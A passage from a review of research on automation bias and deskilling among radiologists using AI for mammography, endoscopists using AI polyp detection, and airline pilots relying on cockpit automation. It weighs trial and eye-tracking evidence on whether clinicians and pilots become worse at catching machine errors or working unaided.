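The experiment had no unaided reading, so it also can't show whether the AI did harm on balance. Suppose a share *p* of the suggestions is wrong, and very experienced readers respond to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study. Their accuracy, in percent, is then 82.3 − 36.8*p*. If they would be right 75% of the time on their own, the AI helps them as long as fewer than about 20% of its suggestions are wrong. If they would be right 80% of the time, the limit drops to about 6%. The formula may overstate readers' accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong, since readers who seldom meet an error may check less carefully and catch fewer than 45.5% of the errors.

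Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than radiologists meet in practice, and that no patient depended on the readings. He takes the results as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them at work. This susceptibility may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

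A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include an unaided reading. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. The figures were 60% and 47% for moderately experienced readers, and 63% both times for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers. Still, the result suggests that experience can protect readers from being misled by a wrong mark.

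### When the AI marks nothing

Experience protected readers much less when the AI missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied 10 readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first viewed 60 mammograms without AI while equipment tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas and gave each one a score. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the program had missed the cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

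On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader caught 10 of them alone and five or six with the program, so the readers had the skill to catch most of the cancers it missed.

The program's false marks did no such damage. On mammograms where the program had marked something harmless, the median reader correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the program drew three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers flagged the mammogram without AI, but only two did after seeing the marks. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

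Both changes could have happened because readers flagged fewer mammograms in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so anything else that made them less likely to recall women six weeks later would look like an effect of the program. The eye-tracking results are some evidence against this explanation. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the program was wrong, but a general change of habit should have affected the other cases too.

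Taib and colleagues think that readers searched less when the program failed to mark the right place. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This drop of about 6% seems small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers they had caught before. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it. That would be a failure of self-trust rather than attention, and an average rate of eye movement can't distinguish the two.

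A missing mark can mislead as badly as a wrong one because it is harder to check. With a mark, the radiologist knows where to look, and a few seconds' inspection may reveal an ordinary blood vessel. To check an unmarked mammogram, she has to search all of it as if she had no AI, and she will seldom find a cancer. In an invented example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the program marks the mammograms of 54 of them and of 994 healthy women. About one in 19 marked mammograms then shows a cancer, compared with about one in 1,500 unmarked ones. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about three cancers that the program had missed. She would be looking for them under roughly the conditions in which, as Bainbridge noted, even motivated people cannot keep up their attention.

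She also gets less feedback when the program marks nothing. When she recalls a woman because of a mark, further tests soon show whether the mark was right. But nobody does further tests if she accepts an unmarked image as normal, and she may never hear about a missed cancer. Her experience will therefore make the absence of marks seem more reliable than it is.

Taib and colleagues advise developers to make their programs miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because readers took 25 seconds over mammograms with none and 34 seconds over those with four or more. The two aims conflict for any given program, because setting it to mark fainter findings produces more marks. A better program could achieve both, but readers would then be even more inclined to take the absence of marks as a sign that there is no cancer.

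Focusing on the areas the AI marks can also improve a reader's work. RSNA (2025) reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists read mammograms more accurately with AI and focused more on suspicious areas. This helps whenever the AI has marked the area containing the cancer, as it usually does in ordinary screening.

### A trial in which screening improved

The strongest evidence in favour of AI in breast screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that, in the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored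 10, which made up about 7% of the total. Readers could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the program's marks only at the end of their reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Together the two papers give these results:

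| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised hardly any more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, so on that measure the trial shows only that screening with AI was not appreciably worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection also rose with AI in the German programme, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and in the Danish programme, from 7.0 to 8.2.

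These results are compatible with the drop from 71% to 39%. The example below uses invented figures for 100 cancers, of which the program marks 80 and misses 20. The share of the program's misses that readers catch is close to what Taib and colleagues measured, and the totals are close to the sensitivities in MASAI.

| | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 cancers the program marks | 60 | 72 |
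| 20 cancers the program misses | 14 | 8 |
| All 100 | 74 | 80 |

The readers have become much worse at catching the software's errors, and they miss six cancers that they would otherwise have found. But the software's marks also lead them to 12 cancers that they would have overlooked, so the screening programme finds six more overall. A hospital that tracked only the total would not see that the readers had become worse at catching errors.

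AI stops helping once the program misses more than a third of cancers, if readers keep the same success rates on the cancers it marks and the ones it misses. At 40%, readers with AI would catch 70 cancers in 100 and readers without it 73. A change of scanner or a faulty software update could push a program that far, and the readers' weakened checking would then lose more cancers than the marks help them find. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on the eye-tracking study, warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook such a change once they are used to a program that performs well. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its program on a separate set of cases.

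### What MASAI can tell about its readers

No one knows whether MASAI's readers became worse at catching the program's misses. To find out, researchers would have to compare how the two groups of readers did on cancers the program misses, but the trial didn't run the program on the standard group's mammograms. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now running it on them. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original images.

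The trial's designers wanted the program's scores to influence radiologists, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias." A low score should make a radiologist less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score should make a radiologist less likely to miss a cancer. But when a woman with cancer gets a low score, the same influence makes the radiologist less inclined to recall her, and usually no second radiologist reads her mammogram.

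MASAI's readers, like those in the eye-tracking study, were willing to overrule the program's warnings. They were instructed to recall the women with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. This is only weak evidence of how readily they would doubt the program's reassurances.

Radiologists with AI found more invasive cancers overall than radiologists without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference is small enough to be chance. It could also be that the program gave these tumours low scores and the readers went along, but Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no sign of unusually low scores for lobular cancers.

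The advantage of AI grew during the trial, from about 20% more cancers detected among the first 80,000 women to 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got used to the program and trusted it more as tests on recalled women confirmed its findings. If so, the radiologists' reliance on the AI increased during the trial, and the results improved with it. But that greater trust would also make it harder for them to question the program when it flags nothing.

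The trial is a poor test of deskilling, however, because its radiologists kept reading some mammograms without AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so about half of their sessions were unaided. If working with the program had made them worse at reading unaided, the standard group's results would have suffered, and AI would have looked better by comparison. There is no sign of a large effect like this, as the standard group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 over the whole trial.

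### Years of reading with AI

Evidence about radiologists' long-term confidence comes mainly from clinicians' reports about themselves and their colleagues. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one specialist in medical AI. Most welcomed the technology. A few had noticed automation bias in colleagues, and one said that some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision instead of trusting their own assessment". Participants attributed this to some colleagues trusting the AI more than their own judgment and others finding it easier to click and move on than to check.

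Participants also described a dependence that grows with use. Clinicians may start out sceptical and later feel uneasy about any examination that the AI hasn't reviewed. One said that people can still work without the AI but feel its absence. This unease resembles Jones's account of self-trust, in which someone can remain competent yet feel that each decision is risky. It could also be reasonable, since a radiologist who knows that AI finds cancers she would miss has reason to worry when it is switched off. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, because nobody measured how well these clinicians worked alone. By contrast, some participants described colleagues who resisted even algorithms that worked, because they wanted the right answer to come from their own knowledge.

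For his review, Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of unassisted performance after exposure to AI. He found one, on colonoscopy, and none on radiologists or on trainee radiologists who had learned alongside AI. He selected the studies alone and doesn't claim to have found them all. But claims that AI does or doesn't deskill radiologists currently rest on analogy with other work.

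Residents may be most at risk. The inexperienced readers in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions most and trusted themselves least. Khumalo and Alaqra's participants feared that younger clinicians would get too little hands-on practice to become confident in their own knowledge, and proposed that trainees redo some of the AI's work by hand. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* describes another simulation in which residents get wrong advice about breast images. Such experiments test for automation bias but don't test for deskilling.

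Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, thinks the aim of radiology training should change. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* lists nine skills for working with AI, such as forming a reading before opening the AI's output and noticing when one has begun to read faster. He points out that none of them is about finding the cancer, and he regards the contest with machines at detection as increasingly settled. But the NHS readers could catch 71% of the program's misses only because they had learned to find cancers themselves. A resident who mastered all nine skills without learning to find cancers might suspect that the program had missed one but have no way to tell.

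A study of whether AI-trained residents learn this skill would need a comparison group trained without AI, because people who have always used the program have no earlier skill to measure against. Such a group may soon be hard to find in Sweden, where many regions have already begun to screen with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

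## Endoscopists working without the AI they had used

Sánchez found only one study of clinicians working without an AI they had been using, and it was about colonoscopy. Several studies since then have examined similar questions. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching a screen for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents that. AI programs draw a box on the live picture around anything that looks like a polyp. A hospital can switch the program off for a day, so that the endoscopist does the same job with the same equipment but without the boxes.

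The usual measure of how well endoscopists search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so the rate depends on the patients as well as the endoscopist. In the Polish study described next, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. An endoscopist whose patients became younger would therefore have a lower rate even without missing more adenomas.

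### A fall at four Polish centres

Four Polish centres took part in a trial of an AI program that switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the program with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the program's introduction to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

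Before the program arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it arrived, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

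The rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts:

| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the other centres had less room to get worse, but they also mention regression to the mean. An unusually high rate over three months is partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average. That could explain why Centre 3's rate fell more than Centre 2's, but not why the four centres' rates fell together, because the centres weren't chosen for having high rates that autumn.

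Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University Hospital, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8 points or more by chance in a dataset this small. That is a good reason to ignore the results of individual endoscopists, who averaged fewer than 100 procedures each, but a weaker objection to the combined figure, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

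The endoscopists don't seem to have missed more of the dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before they started using AI and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. Any loss therefore seems to have been mostly among less advanced adenomas, though these numbers are small.

The average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one is also weak evidence against a loss of vigilance. Less watchful endoscopists should miss second and third adenomas in these patients too. In a simple statistical model where every adenoma became equally harder to spot, the average would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.6. It stayed at 1.9, as one would expect if fewer patients had adenomas, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include the drop.

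### A low rate even with the AI on

On days when the program was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), compared with 28.4% before they had any program. The difference could be chance (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02). The lower rate is still surprising, because Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8 percentage points, and a trial of this same program in which it raised the rate by about a fifth.

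The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If the program raised detection by a fifth in Poland too, endoscopists whose detection rate was 25.3% with it should have had a rate of about 21.1% without it in similar patients. Their actual rate without it was 22.4%, so on that assumption the change in patients explains the whole fall, and the endoscopists had not got worse.

The program may have helped less than that, as AI often does in routine practice. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a different program for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). If the Polish program added nothing, endoscopists whose skills had not declined should have found adenomas in 25.3% of the later patients without it. Differences between the earlier and later patients would then account for about half of the six-point fall,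 and AI exposure could explain the other half.

Budzyń and colleagues favor the explanation that the endoscopists had become worse and the program made up for part of the loss. This is possible, but it requires a larger loss than the headline figure of 6 points. If the patients had not changed and the program still raised detection by a fifth, the rate on AI days should have been about 34%. The endoscopists would therefore have to have lost nearly 9 points on days with AI, compared with 6 on days without it. This might have happened if they left more of the searching to the program when they had it.

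The patients may have differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. The centres had introduced the AI between 25 November and 14 December, and the study excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre. Most of the later period therefore fell after the suspension, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of AI from the effect of a change in patients.

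In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the endoscopists may have been tired, because the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. But that count leaves out the screening examinations that the centres had stopped doing, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less. Withdrawal times would help show whether they were rushing, but the researchers had none. Zhou considers this an important gap because faster withdrawal could by itself lower the detection rate.

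The differences that the researchers measured between patients don't explain the fall. The later patients had a median age of 59 rather than 62, but the share aged 60 or over would have to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the detection rate by 6 points. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas. If the patients do explain the fall, they must differ in some way the records don't capture. That is possible, since the records give no reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases, and Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remain after adjustment.

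If the endoscopists did get worse, trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefits. The program looks useful when 25.3% is compared with 22.4%, but the 22.4% comes from endoscopists who had been using it on other days. The same problem could affect any trial whose doctors alternate between using AI and working without it, as MASAI's radiologists did. Zhou replies that the idea is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI before. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say it was designed to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions, which seems right.

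### No clear loss in Japan or Norway

A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed the hospital's endoscopists from 2021 to 2023 as they worked in both kinds of room. It analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI, after matching the two groups on their characteristics. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived sustained a higher detection rate in the rooms without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

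Three years is long enough for a loss of skill to appear, but endoscopists could also improve in that time for other reasons. A small gain from ordinary experience could offset a small loss from using AI. The study can't rule this out because it had no group of endoscopists who never used AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that endoscopists in the Japanese data found more large adenomas, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suggest that the AI's boxes may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Unlike deskilling, this harm would occur only while the AI was on.

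In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that only 31 cancers were found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and growths that large are hard to overlook with or without the AI's boxes on the screen. The researchers therefore suspect that the patients differed in some way the matching didn't capture.

The reply also reports rates of high-grade adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. But the counts are 79 and 72, which would be 3.4% and 3.1% of two groups of 2,356 patients each. The published percentages may be shares of the growths found rather than of patients. If so, AI would lower them by finding more small adenomas. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, though it could still reflect which patients were examined in which room.

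*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics, who worked first without AI, then with it, then with it taken away altogether. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. They called endoscopists experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study.

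| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists appeared to keep more than half of their gain once the AI was gone, but mostly because of a change in who did the colonoscopies. The three with the lowest rates in the first phase did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last one, which pushed the group's rate up. If every endoscopist had gone back to their own first-phase rate, the group would still have reached about 35.8%. The odds ratio between the first and last phases, which takes account of who did each procedure, was 1.03, so almost all of the apparent gain disappeared. That figure isn't adjusted for the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease (15%, down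 from 26%). Endoscopists found polyps of this size more often in older people and less often in people with that disease, so the change in patients may explain some of the small gain that remained.

For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio, calculated in the same way, was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with no change, but also with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, but the Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a moderate loss in both countries would be compatible with both studies.

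The studies also measured different outcomes, so their odds ratios are not directly comparable. The Polish endoscopists seem to have found fewer of the less advanced adenomas, many of which are small. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed much of a similar decline. But it did count serrated lesions, which are flatter, less obvious growths that the Polish detection rate left out.

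Norway's experienced endoscopists may also have relied very little on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. The European endoscopy society's AI curriculum also describes such aversion as an obstacle. People who mostly ignore an adviser have little chance to become dependent on it. In Poland the program started automatically, though the endoscopists could still ignore the boxes.

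### Lost skill or lapsed attention

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish study measured unaided work while the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured it after AI was no longer available. The typical colonoscopy in the last phase of the Norwegian study took place about four months later than the typical one in the AI phase. If AI causes a lapse that wears off when people stop using it, the lapse would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

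The Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. It also measured unaided work while the same endoscopists were using AI elsewhere in the hospital, and it found no decline. Something else must differ between Poland and Japan, perhaps the endoscopists, how they used AI, or the change in Poland's patients.

Still, if AI did cause the fall in Poland, a lapse in attention is more likely than a loss of skill. The endoscopists were still getting plenty of practice, performing 648 unaided colonoscopies in the later period compared with 795 in the earlier one. Osmani also doubts that clinicians with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wonders whether they had only changed their habits.

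Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their paper, they and their colleagues suppose that people who over-rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, but they didn't measure any of these things. Bhuta points out that an endoscopist can miss a polyp by failing to notice it on the screen or by failing to expose the fold of bowel that hides it. He thinks any effect of AI would have to be on noticing, much as drivers may pay less attention in a car that can drive itself.

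In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes a shorter distance when an AI was marking polyps, and they more often mistook normal bowel for a polyp. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that endoscopists with AI wait for it to draw a box instead of searching systematically. But the experiment didn't test whether people kept searching less after the AI was turned off. The Polish endoscopists knew when there would be no boxes, so lapsed attention could explain their results only if a habit formed on AI days persisted on the other days.

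Another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), proposes that endoscopists redirect their attention rather than lose it. With AI watching for polyps, they may spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden folds and deciding which growths matter. The letter calls this skill reallocation and considers it harmless so long as hospitals preserve the abilities that people need when the AI fails. The steady number of advanced adenomas found in Poland fits this idea. But the letter's claim that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening is too strong, because the study did not record how the endoscopists searched or what they did with any attention they saved.

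Researchers could tell a lapse from a loss of skill by tracking detection after they switch the AI off permanently. A lapse should be greatest in the first procedures and fade over days or weeks as endoscopists get used to searching alone again. A lost skill should return more slowly, at a rate that depends on how many colonoscopies they do. Pedersen and colleagues report only one detection rate for the whole last phase, which could hide a brief dip at the start. Researchers would also need a comparison group that never used AI to separate recovery from ordinary improvement.

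If endoscopists' attention has lapsed, a hospital might be able to restore it by telling them that the program has failed, although the Polish endoscopists knew that theirs was off and may have done worse anyway. Endoscopists who have lost skill would need retraining. A warning doesn't help when a program is running but has stopped recognising some type of polyp, because the overseer has to notice the failure while the boxes are still appearing. None of these studies counted how many of the program's misses the endoscopists caught.

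### Trainees, veterans and confidence

The Polish endoscopists had learned colonoscopy long before AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never develop a skilled endoscopist's search patterns if a program always points out the polyps. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study in Kraków, compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. The AI-trained endoscopists, however, did better. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies each endoscopist performed after training, all without AI, they found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others.

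The AI-trained group also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat or have no stalk. They seem to have taken about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though 38% of the withdrawal times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training, including false ones, led trainees to inspect the bowel more closely. If so, a program that is often wrong could train people well, because they have to check each alert themselves.

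Although the study covers 6,000 patients, it compares only six endoscopists. Its narrow confidence intervals reflect how precisely it measured those six and are little guide to how another six would perform. Earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so one unusually good endoscopist in a group of three could produce much of the difference. The two groups may also have had different mentors. In Norway, where the inexperienced endoscopists served as their own comparison, the benefit of AI did not clearly last after they stopped using it. But they had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so AI had less chance to shape their first habits.

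How much endoscopists rely on AI may depend on how long they have been practising. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI. Those early in their careers described it as extra eyes. They tended to respond to every alert, and said the AI made them more confident and less afraid of missing something. Those in mid-career mostly relied on their own search, used the AI as a backup, and had learned to ignore its false alarms. Most of those late in their careers stopped using it because they found the alerts distracting and rarely useful. Several tried it again every few months and were disappointed each time.

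These patterns come from only 13 people across three career stages, and Barkun and colleagues call them preliminary. They do suggest why studies of experienced endoscopists might find little dependence, since many veterans would stop using AI if they could. They also suggest that people with the least skill to fall back on rely on AI most, as with the inexperienced mammogram readers. The veterans' readiness to dismiss alerts could be sound judgment or overconfidence. The interviews can't show which, because they didn't compare anyone's opinion of the program with how often it was right.

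Neither the interviews nor the Polish, Japanese, Norwegian and trainee studies measured self-confidence. The interviews were mainly about trust in the AI, and when early-career endoscopists said it made them more confident, they were describing work with the program on. They could still feel less sure than before once it was off. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2025), Omer Ahmad of University College London listed reduced diagnostic confidence among the possible causes of the Polish fall, but he was not reporting a finding.

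Asking endoscopists about their confidence would measure it better than detection rates would. An endoscopist who is unsure about a bump can remove it and let a pathologist decide, so someone who had lost confidence might remove more harmless tissue and find just as many adenomas. Endoscopists working with the program off also never have to decide whether to overrule it, which takes more nerve than removing a doubtful bump. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that clinicians may feel it is safer to agree with the program, since they would have to defend overruling it if they turned out to be wrong.

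## Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand

Researchers were studying how automation affects pilots long before hospitals gave endoscopists AI. Cockpit automation follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas the programs that mark polyps and tumours were trained on examples. Cockpit automation also does most of the flying while the pilots supervise.

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold the heading, altitude or speed the pilots choose, and an autothrottle sets engine power. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point to the next. Another computer monitors the instruments and alerts the pilots to failures. The flight director calculates which way to steer and shows this on a display, and either the pilot or the autopilot does the steering.

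Pilots enter the route, choose the automation modes, check that the aircraft is doing what they intended, and take over when something goes wrong. Most of their hand flying is just after take-off and just before landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flying time (cited in the DOT Office of Inspector General's 2016 audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*).

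### Sixteen pilots with the automation removed

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with full automation, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle still on, and then by hand with only the basic instruments. They also navigated by radio beacons without the flight management computer. A copilot carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

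The researchers counted a target as missed when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. During the descent, the pilots missed 1 of 48 altitude targets with full automation and 5 of 48 in each of the two hand-flown conditions. They missed 4 of 48 speed targets with full automation, 11 with the flight director and autothrottle, and 7 with the basic instruments. Chance could explain these differences. The pilots did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flown conditions.

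The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. Eleven said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two ever turned off the flight director as well.

Navigation without the computer went much worse. All 16 had learned to navigate by beacons, and none still practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made an error |
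| --- | --- |
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final course to the runway | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four of them read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it.

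Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the computer that announces failures. When the altimeter on the pilot's side began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter. Twelve strayed from their altitude because they followed the faulty instrument and disregarded the flight director. Their readiness to disagree with the automation made things worse, because the automation was right.

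When every airspeed indicator gave false readings, all 16 pilots noticed and 15 worked out the problem. Even so, 15 slowed down until they set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. The pilots' trouble came after they noticed the error, when they had to work out which source to believe and what to do.

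The best predictor of these errors was how often a pilot's mind wandered. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something else. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was available and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). These figures are rough because there were only 16 pilots, and the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

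Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the automation handles it get mental practice, and that those who let their minds wander lose the skill. But they measured mind-wandering and errors in the same session, so the pilots whose minds wandered may have made errors because they were distracted that day, not because they had lost skill. It is similarly unclear whether the Polish endoscopists had lost skill or were just paying less attention.

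The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation. Keeping track of a flight in one's head may be harder than holding an altitude, and pilots fresh from training might make many of the same errors. An experiment published in 1971 gives Casner and colleagues some support. Pilots in that experiment trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their grasp of the aircraft's position declined a lot. These results fit Bainbridge's remark that knowledge fades without use better than her worry that manual skill does.

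Other evidence on hand flying is less reassuring. The DOT Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 study that scored pilots from 1 to 5 on manoeuvres flown by hand, with 4 as the standard that the FAA requires. Pilots averaged below that standard on both take-offs (3.2) and holding patterns (2.4), which are loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. The gap between the two scores roughly fits Casner's distinction, because pilots regularly take off by hand, while a holding pattern also requires them to keep track of position and time.

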